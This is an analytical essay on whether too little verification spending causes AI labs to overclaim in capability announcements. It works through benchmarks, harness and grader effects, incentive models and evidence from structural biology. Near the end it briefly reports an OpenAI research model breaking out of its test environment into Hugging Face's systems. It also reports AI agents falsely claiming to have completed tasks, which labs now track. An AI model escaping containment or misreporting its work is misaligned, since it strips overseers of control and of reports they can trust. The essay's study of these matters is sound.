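# Does Underinvestment in Engineering and Verification Cause Overclaiming in AI Capability Announcements?

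## What counts as an overclaim, and what the causal claim says

Capability announcements are the launch posts, papers, tables of test scores and demonstrations through which AI companies and researchers tell the public what their systems can do. Buyers use them to choose products, and regulators rely on similar test scores. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for sorting AI models by systemic risk, and that developers of the riskier models have heavier duties.

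Some AI capability announcements turn out to be too strong. One explanation is that the field funds headline results but underfunds the engineering and testing that would show whether those results hold up. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "too strong" and "cause" mean.

### The terms

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch post for the model of the same name, is a typical capability announcement. In it, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and published about forty scores alongside the claim.

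An overclaim is a claim that overstates what a system can do under the conditions the claim implies, whether or not the speaker knows it. For example, a company overclaims if it announces that its assistant books flights correctly when the assistant picks the wrong date one time in five. An underclaim is a claim or score that understates what the system can do.

Verification means checking whether a claim is true. For the flight company, that could mean rerunning its test on new itineraries before publishing, or handing the test to outsiders. Nobody has settled how much verification is enough. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments, that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

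Most numbers in announcements come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare AI systems. GPQA, for instance, consists of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Nobody can test a system on every input it will ever meet, so a benchmark score serves as a substitute. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives two conditions for the substitution to work: the model must not have trained on the benchmark's data, and it must have learned the concept behind the questions instead of an accidental cue. Image classifiers that recognise cows mainly when there is grass in the picture fail the second condition.

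Contamination, where test questions or answers appear in the model's training data, violates the first condition. OpenAI addressed this possibility in its launch post. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but old flaws are public and the model may have read about them. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws from the preceding three months, and Astra scored 39.0% on it. Contamination may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, and the new set may also be harder for other reasons.

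A score also depends on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, its memory and how its context is managed. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, ran Astra in two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At maximum reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% in a minimal harness that carries forward only the notes the model keeps, and 98.6% in one that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. A run in the second harness at a lower effort setting scored 99.9%.

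A grader is the program, person or model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes one that expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" wrong. The grader was part of CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published research, on which Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. The score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed that fault and several others and gave the model a less restrictive harness. If Anthropic had published the 42%, it would have underclaimed.

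### Three gaps inside one overclaim

An announcement can be too strong in more than one place. Take an invented example. A company launches a bug-fixing assistant and writes that it "fixes four out of five bugs", which implies 80%. The company's own test gave 76%. Someone later repeats the test with a repaired grader, several tries per bug, and fresh bugs that the model cannot have met in training, and gets 70%. Programmers who try the assistant on their own code see it succeed half the time. The full distance from announcement to experience is 30 points:

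80 − 50 = (80 − 76) + (76 − 70) + (70 − 50) = 4 + 6 + 20

| Gap | Where it lies | Size in the invented example | Work that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording gap | Between what the announcement implies and the measured score | 4 points | Reading the company's own results |
| Measurement gap | Between the measured score and true performance on that kind of test | 6 points | Repeat runs, grader audits, fresh questions |
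| Use gap | Between test performance and performance in use | 20 points | Trials on users' own tasks |

How much of the 30 points counts as overclaim depends on what the company wrote. All 30 count if it wrote "Fixes four out of five of your bugs", because that is a claim about the customer's own bugs. If it had written "76% on our bug benchmark", the claim would have covered only the benchmark's conditions, and only the 6-point measurement gap would count. The 20 points would still matter to a buyer, but the claim would not have ruled them out.

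More checking is most directly relevant to the measurement gap. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) formalizes part of this gap by distinguishing "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact questions in a benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Readers usually want to know generalized accuracy, but the number they get may only support a claim about benchmark accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are a sample from that universe, and NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

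If a benchmark has n pass-or-fail questions and a model's success rate is p, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a 70% success rate, the standard error is about 4.6 points on 100 bugs, so two properly run tests of that size could easily differ by 6 points by chance. On 1,000 bugs it is about 1.4 points. A larger sample doesn't fix a contaminated question or a broken grader, so someone has to check for those.

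A benchmark score can also understate what a model can do, as happened with CORE-Bench. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports another case, involving GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. With that reasoning retained and long histories condensed, it scored 38.3%. OpenAI obviously prefers the higher score, but the settings that produced it also match how the company runs the model in its products.

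Checking can also expose the use gap if it is done where people use the product. The developer can then either shrink the claim or improve the product, and improving the product takes engineering, not verification. Several sources give evidence that the gap is real. In comments to NIST, Princeton University researchers said their preliminary findings, from more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 frontier models, were consistent with a growing number of field reports of AI agents doing worse in deployment than on benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites work by Meimandi and colleagues, who found that tests of AI agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims people base on them. Part of the problem is that an average score hides reliability, meaning how consistently a system succeeds across repeated tries. The 20 points in the example are an illustration, not an estimate.

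The wording gap, by contrast, can exist even when the company knows the truth, because someone writes the sentence after the measurement is in. The company in the example already has the 76% result, so it doesn't need another month of testing to correct "four out of five".

*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a 2024 essay by Chan, a researcher who works on model evaluations, gives a real case of accurate figures making a misleading comparison. OpenAI's 2024 launch post for GPT-4o showed the model scoring 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, beside lower scores for its rivals. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, while the rivals' scores came from tests without that prompt. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The caption disclosed the prompting for GPT-4o but obscured that the rivals had been tested without it.

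Chan judges that headline claims often mislead, while specific claims about benchmark scores are "almost always correct". If that is right, a good share of overclaiming comes from the wording gap, which extra testing does least to fix, and this weakens the case for blaming underinvestment in testing. But this is one researcher's reading of a handful of launches from 2022 to 2024, not a count. Chan also sets aside models that trained on the test questions, which is one of the problems verification is meant to catch.

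### Comparing a claim with its evidence

In September 2025, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) published a method for this in *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). The method is to establish exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. For the first step, a reader has to decide whether the claim concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or an abstraction such as "intelligence" or "reasoning". A claim needs more evidence the further it moves from what was measured.

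Their worked case is GPQA, on which experts with PhDs get only about 65% right. They take three claims that people might rest on a high score, each broader than the last:

- The system can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The benchmark mostly supports this.
- The system can accurately answer graduate-level questions across specialized scientific fields. This needs more than the benchmark provides, since GPQA has no medicine or engineering and no open-ended questions.
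- The system has general reasoning abilities at graduate level. The benchmark largely fails to support this. A developer would have to show, among other things, that high scorers also do well on reasoning tasks outside science.

The score is the same in all three cases, and only the wording changes. The researchers did the grading themselves and call it subjective, but the direction is hard to dispute.

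The same questions apply to the Astra launch. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%, and its table put that figure beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra ran in its own harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from ARC Prize's standard harness. The evidence therefore supports the claim about Astra in OpenAI's harness, but not the comparison with Sol. The like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still an enormous jump. The Next Web also reported that OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the 99.9%. That claim is broader still, and ARC Prize, which built the test, declined to make it.

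Stanford HAI's three questions work well on the wording gap and prompt readers to ask about the use gap. They are much weaker on the measurement gap, because a reader who answers all three from a published announcement still cannot tell whether a rerun would produce a similar score.

### Three readings of the causal claim

"Underinvestment in verification causes overclaiming" can mean at least three things. They differ in what they imply would happen to overclaiming if verification increased while the competitive pressure on developers stayed the same.

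The direct reading of the causal claim is that missing checks produce overclaims even with incentives held fixed. Developers publish wrong numbers because nobody caught a contaminated question or a lenient grader. More verification should then reduce overclaims, mostly in the measurement gap and, where the checks cover real use, in the use gap. But missing checks also let through errors that make models look worse, as in the CORE-Bench and ARC-AGI-3 cases. Missing checks alone would produce overclaims on balance only if the uncaught errors inflate results more than they lower them.

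On the amplifier reading, claims lean upward because developers report selectively, publishing the best of several results without saying how many there were. Weak verification lets that bias through. Say that selection adds 10 points to a typical score and that checks remove a share c of the inflation. The remaining overclaim is 10 × (1 − c) points, so raising c from 0.2 to 0.7 cuts it from 8 points to 3. If developers do not select, the same checks barely change the average claim. Extra runs count as verification only if the developer reports them all, because otherwise they are just more results to choose from.

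On the symptom reading, competitive pressure causes both underinvestment in verification and overclaiming, and neither causes the other. A company in a hurry to beat a rival cuts its testing short and also writes a bolder announcement. More verification under the same pressure should then not reduce overclaims, because the company would make the same claims even with more reliable test results.

One episode can fit all three explanations. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that some of Astra's figures had changed in the model's favour around the launch. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI told the magazine that scores routinely shift in the final hours before a release because the model version, harness and grading are all still changing. That sounds like unfinished checking, whether from too little effort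 or because of the launch date. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy spoke of "benchmaxxing", a form of selection that involves rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves.

One reading need not explain every gap. The direct reading could be right about broken graders while the symptom reading is right about headlines. Finding that developers who check less also overclaim more would not settle the matter, since all three readings predict it. Better evidence would come from cases where checking increased for some outside reason, such as a new rule or a fall in its cost, while competition between developers stayed the same.

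## Why labs and researchers may spend too little on checking

All three readings of the causal claim assume that developers check too little. Judging that requires a standard for how much checking is enough, since nobody can check everything and some checks aren't worth doing. The incentive argument uses a standard based on comparing what a check is worth to the developer with what it is worth to everyone.

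### The incentive argument

Take the invented company with the bug-fixing assistant again, and suppose it could spend another month auditing its test before launch. The audit costs c, counting both wages and the sales lost to the delay. With probability p, it finds an error that matters. If that error reached the announcement, it would do total harm H to the company, its customers and anyone else who relied on the number, and the company itself would bear a share s of that harm. The audit is worth doing for everyone taken together if pH > c, but it pays the company only if psH > c. Underinvestment is what happens in between:

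psH < c < pH

Suppose an audit costs $5 million and has a 60% chance of finding an error that would cause $10 million of harm, of which the company would bear 30%. The audit prevents $6 million of expected harm, but only $1.8 million of that would have fallen on the company, so it skips the audit, even if everyone involved is honest. If the total expected harm is less than the cost of the audit, skipping it is sensible, so a low level of checking does not prove underinvestment.

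The incentive argument holds that AI announcements combine a high c with a low s. The cost c is high because a headline result brings press coverage, customers and investors at launch, and if a company waits a month, a rival may announce something better.

Checking can raise a claim, though people often say it can only lower one. The repairs to CORE-Bench, for example, raised a model's score. But developers have much more reason to look for a broken grader when a score is surprisingly low than when it is surprisingly high, so the errors that survive will mostly be ones that inflate scores. The direct reading, that too little checking causes overclaiming, depends on this upward bias.

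Outsiders also cannot see how much checking a developer did. A score of 76% looks the same in a table whether it came from one hurried run or from a month of audits. Customers therefore can't pay extra for a carefully checked score, and a company whose audits lower its score from 76% to 70% looks worse than a competitor that didn't audit.

Finally, errors surface late, and other people bear much of the harm. A programmer may need weeks to notice that a coding assistant fixes half of their bugs instead of the advertised four out of five, and may blame their own code. By then the company has been paid and may have replaced the model. The company can even benefit overall if the inflated number wins customers who never leave.

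Developers themselves need accurate results to decide which training methods work. If the argument is right, the shortage should therefore be mainly in checks that serve outsiders, such as independent audits and trials on customers' own tasks.

### Fifty years of the same complaint

The complaint is much older than today's AI companies. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) traces it to 1976, when the AI researcher Drew McDermott accused colleagues of abandoning self-discipline and warned that "if we can't criticize ourselves, someone else will save us the trouble". Other researchers raised similar concerns in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s.

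The best-known version of this argument in modern machine learning is *Winner's Curse? On Pace, Progress, and Empirical Rigor* (2018), a short position paper by Sculley, Snoek, Rahimi and Wiltschko. They observed that the field's empirical rigor may not have kept up with its empirical results, and they blamed incentives. Researchers got published by "winning", or beating the previous best score, so they had less reason to find out why a method worked. The paper points to cases where this had slowed progress, including later studies in which properly tuned older methods did as well as newer ones. It recommends, among other remedies, tuning the comparison methods as carefully as one's own and reporting at least one negative result.

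Sambasivan and colleagues gave the argument some field evidence in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021). They interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building systems for high-stakes uses such as cancer detection. They looked for "data cascades", in which neglected data problems cause compounding trouble downstream, and found at least one in 92% of the interviews and two or more in 45%. The practitioners described data work as slow and poorly rewarded compared with building models. The damage often appeared only after deployment, which fits the part of the argument about errors that surface late. But these were practitioners' own accounts, and the researchers had chosen fields where data is hard to get, so the 92% is not a rate for AI in general. The study also concerns data quality, not the accuracy of announcements.

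*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to today's models. It contrasts AI benchmarks with exams such as the SAT, which have proctors, identity checks and appeals. AI developers can train on test questions or report results selectively, often within the field's current norms, and Wohnig and colleagues think this favours well-funded teams over cautious ones. They also repeat the point that dataset work has lower status than model work.

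Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, describe an "incentive gradient" in AI safety testing. Pressure to deploy quickly, competition between countries and the convenience of simple tests all push towards checking a model's outputs instead of its inner workings. They present this as a reason to expect the problem to persist, not as a proven cause.

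*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a small pilot whose results fit the pattern one would expect if researchers spend too little on checking. Nine of ten AI alignment papers substantively discussed their own limitations, which takes a few paragraphs. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim, any of which would take much more work. The evidence is limited because one person coded all ten papers, the sample is very small, and these were research papers rather than product launches.

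Most of this literature consists of position papers that draw on each other, so their agreement is weak evidence. The complaint that researchers check too little also dates back to 1976. If they have checked too little ever since, that alone can't explain why some announcements overclaim and others don't, or show whether overclaiming is getting worse.

### How careless methods spread without intent

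The company in the example skips its audit after weighing the costs. Smaldino and McElreath showed in *The natural selection of bad science* (2016) that a field can drift into careless work even if nobody weighs those costs.

They simulated a population of 100 labs. Each lab tests hypotheses, of which 10% are true, and publishes only positive results. A lab has a power W, the probability that it detects a true hypothesis, and an effort level e, which runs from 1 to 100. More effort lowers the rate of false positives, α, but also slows the lab down:

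α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

chance of testing a new hypothesis in each period = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

At regular intervals, an old lab closes and a lab with many publications founds a new one. The new lab inherits its founder's methods with small random changes, so it can be careless without ever choosing to be.

Effort collapses because labs that put in less effort publish more, so their methods take over. The labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. Over 1,000 periods, such a lab tests about 625 hypotheses and publishes about 78 positive results, 36% of them false. A lab with the same power and the minimum effort has a false-positive rate of 67%. It tests 1,000 hypotheses and publishes 680 positive results, almost nine times as many, and 88% of them are false.

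Smaldino and McElreath then let labs replicate each other's findings and made the penalty for a failed replication 100 times as large as the reward for a new finding. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. Selection favours the most successful labs, and these include some careless ones that were lucky enough not to get caught.

The model fits academic machine learning fairly well, because students carry their supervisors' habits to new groups and researchers copy whatever evaluation setup led to a published improvement. It fits the leading AI companies less well, because there are only a handful of them, they rarely go out of business, and their managers can decide to change how they test.

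The simulation assumes that only 10% of hypotheses are true, whereas a claim that a company's new flagship model beats its old one is usually true. If 90% of the hypotheses were true, only about 8% of findings would be false, even at the labs with minimum effort. Careless testing could still exaggerate how much better the new model is, but the simulation treats hypotheses only as true or false, so it doesn't capture the size of an exaggeration.

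You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, reach a similar result with researchers who do choose deliberately. A researcher splits one unit of effort between making a claim true, e, and making it look good, 1 − e. Reviewers properly check a share q of papers and judge the rest by cheap signals such as benchmark gains. The researcher's payoff is

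f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

where f is the return on real work, which rises ever more slowly, and γ is the return on polish. At the best interior split, f′(e) = (1 − q)γ. Suppose f(e) = 2e − e² and γ = 3. If reviewers check 80% of papers, the researcher puts 70% of their effort into truth. At 50% the figure is 25%, and once reviewers check only a third of papers it is zero.

In the model by You and colleagues, the share of claims checked depends on reviewers' capacity relative to the number of claims and the effort each check takes, so a surge in claims lowers that share even if the total amount of checking doesn't fall. A venue can also keep its reputation for a while after effort has collapsed. But a lack of checks doesn't by itself inflate scores, because the model assumes that errors in signals that take little effort to assess average out to zero. Fewer checks make scores noisier, and inflation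 has to come from researchers who chase those signals. The model is therefore closer to the amplifier reading than to the direct one.

### Releasing early and repairing later

Software companies had a reason to ship unfinished products long before chatbots. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that can either remove bugs before release or release early and patch later. The key assumption is that a patch has a fixed cost, so sending it to a million customers costs almost nothing more than sending it to one. A carmaker, by contrast, has to pay to repair each car.

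In a simplified version, releasing early earns a firm $20 more per customer, after allowing for the annoyance the bugs cause, but patching later costs $1 million more than fixing the bugs beforehand. A firm with 1,000 customers would gain only $20,000 by releasing early, so it should wait, while a firm with a million customers would gain $20 million and should ship. The case for releasing a buggier product early therefore gets stronger as the market grows.

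The 2006 published version of *Sell First, Fix Later* adds that a software monopolist releases with more bugs than a comparable maker of physical goods, but later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. This is presumably because a monopolist sells to fewer people than would be ideal, so it has less reason to release early. Releasing a product early with bugs can therefore be good for customers, who get to use it sooner. The 2003 paper also finds that when two firms compete, the one whose product offers more value releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, and spends more on patching. The competitive case is closer to the AI market, where several companies offer similar products.

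The model fits AI products that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can replace the AI model for every user at once. It also fits score tables to some extent, because changing them takes little more than editing a web page. Fortune reported that some of GPT-6 Astra's figures changed around its launch.

Other parts of the analogy are weaker. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line of code, but an AI model that picks the wrong flight date one time in five has no such line. Fixing it may take more training, which may break something else. A company can't easily fix a claim either, since people who read the original headline may never see the correction. Most importantly, the analogy explains why a firm would release a flawed product, but not why it would describe that product as flawless. A company can launch an assistant early and state its error rate. It overclaims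 only if the announcement implies more testing than was done or better performance than the assistant delivers.

### What happened when biologists raced

The best evidence that racing makes people less careful comes from biology. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures. To work out a structure, a lab typically grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model to the resulting pattern. Spending longer on the crystals or the fitting generally gives a better structure.

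Unlike most fields, this one has objective measures of how well a team did the work, separate from how important the work is. Hill and Stein combined three of them into an index: how fine a detail the X-ray data resolve, how well the model fits data held back from the fitting, and how many of the protein's bond angles are implausible. The archive calculates or validates these figures itself, so researchers can't exaggerate them. Hill and Stein measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the finished structure. Their main sample had 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive.

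To measure competition, Hill and Stein identified priority races, in which a second team had already deposited its structure of the same protein when the first team's was released. About 7% of structures were in such a race. But scientists rush when they fear rivals, whether or not those rivals exist. So Hill and Stein also estimated each project's potential, meaning the number of citations its structure would be expected to attract, using only facts known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, and they were also finished faster and less well.

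Controlling for protein size, in case important proteins are harder to study, reduced the quality effect by only about a tenth. The drop in quality also appeared within the work of individual lead researchers, so careless people choosing exciting projects does not fully explain it.

The strongest test uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs, and cared less about being first. If high-potential proteins were just harder, the quality of these groups' structures should have dropped as much for those proteins as it did at other labs. It dropped much less, and the groups spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins than on others. Hill and Stein use the difference between these groups and other labs as their preferred estimate of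 the effect of competition, and they consider it conservative.

| Comparison | Effect on speed | Effect on quality or checks |
|---|---|---|
| High- against low-potential structures, ordinary labs | About two and a half months faster | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups | More than four months faster | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
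| Survey of 309 structural biologists, rival likely against rival unlikely | 11 months instead of 17 | Index of planned checks 3.4% lower |

Hill and Stein ran their survey as an experiment. They told some biologists, chosen at random, that another team was almost certainly working on the same project, and told the others that this was unlikely. They then asked how long the work would take and which checks each person would do before submitting. Expecting a competitor reduced planned checks slightly overall, but reduced substantive ones, such as replicating key experiments, by 5% to 10%. A wider survey of 8,237 scientists gave broadly similar results in other fields, but did not cover computer science.

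Later teams repaired most of the lost quality, but the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years, and usually someone had to redo the experiment from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

The reward for finishing first did not need to be enormous to produce this behaviour. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and that the winners got more of the attention but far from all of it.

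All this applies to AI only by analogy. Hill and Stein list three conditions for the same effect to occur elsewhere: researchers agree on which projects matter, coming second carries a penalty, and quality comes more from steady work than from lucky breakthroughs. AI launches seem to meet all three. Developers chase the same well-known benchmarks, the first to set a record gets the headlines, and auditing a grader is steady work.

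But a rushed protein structure isn't an overclaim, because the archive records its resolution and a drug designer can see that it is too coarse to use. The study therefore supports only half of the causal chain, from competition to less careful work. Whether careless work leads to exaggerated claims depends on whether others can see its quality, and in AI they often can't. The study also doesn't vary checking while holding competition fixed, so it can't rule out that too little checking is a symptom of competition rather than itself a cause of overclaiming.

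AI also has no good equivalent of the structural-genomics groups. Public bodies such as NIST test models under less commercial pressure, but they don't build frontier models, so nobody can use them to compare how developers behave under more and less of that pressure.

### Whether reputation solves the problem

The main reply to the incentive argument is that inaccurate claims are bad for business. The economists Klein and Leffler argued in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that a firm keeps its promises if the future profits it would lose by breaking them exceed what it would gain by cheating once. Reputation raises s, the share of the harm that the company bears. AI developers depend heavily on repeat business, because many customers pay monthly or by use and can switch to a rival. Large customers can also run their own tests before they sign a contract.

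ARC Prize, The Next Web and Fortune all scrutinized Astra's scores from outside OpenAI. But none of them is a rival developer, although rivals have the skill and the motive to check. More importantly, all three worked from results that OpenAI or ARC Prize had made public, so they could compare a table with its footnote but could not see how many runs OpenAI had done or which errors it had never looked for. It is also unclear whether the exposure lost OpenAI any customers, and without some loss of that kind, reputation gives a lab little reason to check its own results.

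Chan finds that specific benchmark claims are nearly always correct, while headlines often mislead. This is roughly what one would expect if concern for reputation keeps labs accurate where outsiders can check their claims. Anyone with access to a model can try to reproduce its score, but no test settles whether it is the world's most intelligent. A reproducible score can still be inflated if the model trained on the benchmark's questions.

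In structural biology, researchers did worse work on the projects that more people would read about than on their other projects. This is evidence against the reputation argument, because scientists' careers depend on their reputations and their best-known work should therefore be their most careful. However, the archive introduced automatic quality reports only in 2013, after most of the structures in the sample, so the study doesn't show what happens when everyone can easily see a structure's quality.

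Competition can also affect how companies behave after release. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, found that the time software vendors took to patch a flaw depended partly on which other vendors shared it. This is evidence that software firms respond to each other on quality, but it concerns repairs to known flaws. A company can patch those quickly and still do little testing before launch.

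Reputation should discourage overclaiming most where customers notice failures quickly and can trace them to the claim. A programmer who uses a coding assistant every day will find out within weeks whether it fixes four out of five bugs as claimed, and can cancel if it doesn't. Someone who uses an assistant for legal research because they don't know the law may never find out that an answer was wrong.

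## Whether spending on checking has actually fallen

The incentive argument implies that developers check less than would be best for everyone, which is different from checking less than they used to. People who complain about underinvestment often suggest that checking has also declined. A decline could mean three things, and each needs different data to test.

| Claim | Data it would need | What is public |
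|---|---|---|
| Absolute fall: developers spend less on checking than before | Staff, computing and hours spent on evaluation, year by year | Mainly press reports about testing time at one company |
| Relative fall: checking gets a smaller share of the budget | The same figures, plus spending on capabilities | Almost nothing |
| Growing backlog: checking has grown more slowly than the work needed to check the claims | The cost of a thorough check, the number of claims, and how many got one | Costs from academic projects and a few counts of missing checks |

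Spending on checking can rise in dollars while falling as a share of the development budget and as a share of what thorough checking would cost. Suppose the company with the bug-fixing assistant doubles its checking budget from $1 million to $2 million while its development budget grows from $20 million to $80 million. Its assistant now takes on longer jobs, so checking its claims thoroughly would cost $5 million, up from $1 million. The company and its critics could then both truthfully make opposite claims, because spending on checking has doubled but has fallen from 5% of the development budget to 2.5%, and now covers 40% of what is needed instead of all of it.

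There is too little public evidence to show that spending on checking has fallen across the industry, in either absolute or relative terms. The evidence for a growing backlog is stronger, but it comes mostly from academic work rather than developers' own accounts.

Most of what developers publish also concerns safety testing, which is only a proxy for checking capability claims. The two share some staff and tools, but safety testing mainly guards against missing a dangerous ability, while readers of a launch post need protection from scores that are too high. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes running additional evaluations of Astra's hacking ability and concluding that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Those evaluations reduced the risk of underrating Astra but would not have caught an inflated score elsewhere in the launch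 post.

### Testing time, paperwork and release dates

The best-known evidence that spending on checking has fallen in absolute terms is a Financial Times report from April 2025. It found that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models.

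The cuts affected safety testing, and perhaps other testing too. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, describes the people affected as those who assess the "risks and performance" of OpenAI's models. It also says that testing had lost resources as well as time, and that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter.

The report is hard to dismiss because it draws on eight sources, but it covers one company and compares recent models with a single older one. The number of days spent testing is also a poor measure of how much testing was done. A week on 1,000 machines provides more computing than six months on 20, so a company that automates its tests could run more of them in less time. But automation can't easily replace the time people need to notice an odd result, work out what caused it and design another test, and a week leaves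 little time for that.

Some documentation also came late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before it published a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its equivalent document, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI published that same month, promised that the company would keep publishing its findings on dangerous capabilities "with each frontier model release", but OpenAI decides which models count as frontier models. A company can also run tests without publishing them, so a missing document doesn't show that it skipped them.

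Release dates are another weak measure. If new models come out faster, testers have less time for each, unless they start earlier or work on several at once. In 2026 there was also pressure to slow releases. In July, one of OpenAI's research models broke out of its test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI tightened its controls in response. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicted that this would lengthen release cycles and put the extra computing during development at 20%. That is one of the few public figures for computing used for oversight, but it covers safety monitoring, not the checking of benchmark scores.

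### A transparency score that rose and then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their models. It is the closest thing to a yearly series covering several companies. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, and that scores improved in every area. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average of 40.69.

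At face value, the companies lost most of their earlier gain, but the researchers designed new indicators for the 2025 edition, so some of the drop may come from a harder test. The results also depend on how the researchers gathered information. They approached 23 companies, seven of which prepared their own reports, and wrote six more reports themselves. Companies that decline to take part may well be more secretive than those that agree.

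Scores also vary widely around the average. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while the other 12 companies average about 36. IBM's score shows that a company can meet nearly all of the new indicators if it wants to, so it is harder to blame the low average on unreasonable questions.

Even a clean fall in the index would be evidence about disclosure, not about spending on verification. A developer could double its testing but publish less of it, and its score would drop. Disclosure still matters for the incentive argument, since customers can't reward checks they can't see.

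### What developers have added

There is also evidence that checking has grown. System cards now cover failures that bear directly on whether a product does what its maker says. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, who study false reports by AI agents, note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models report scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes overclaiming success among the misbehaviours tracked. Developers have also paid for some checks of the tests. In August 2024, for instance, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems screened by humans. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes, however, that OpenAI retired the set in February 2026.

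The biggest formal change is in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further evaluations and publishes capability and safety results in a system card. Outside testers also evaluate the most capable models. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or cancel the release.

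Safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough, are less far along. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so they are not yet an established practice.

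These commitments go well beyond what the 2025 press reports describe, and they make it hard to argue that spending at OpenAI has simply declined. But they mostly concern containing and monitoring models. Safety work can even interrupt capability testing. From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models while it investigated how one had reached the internet.

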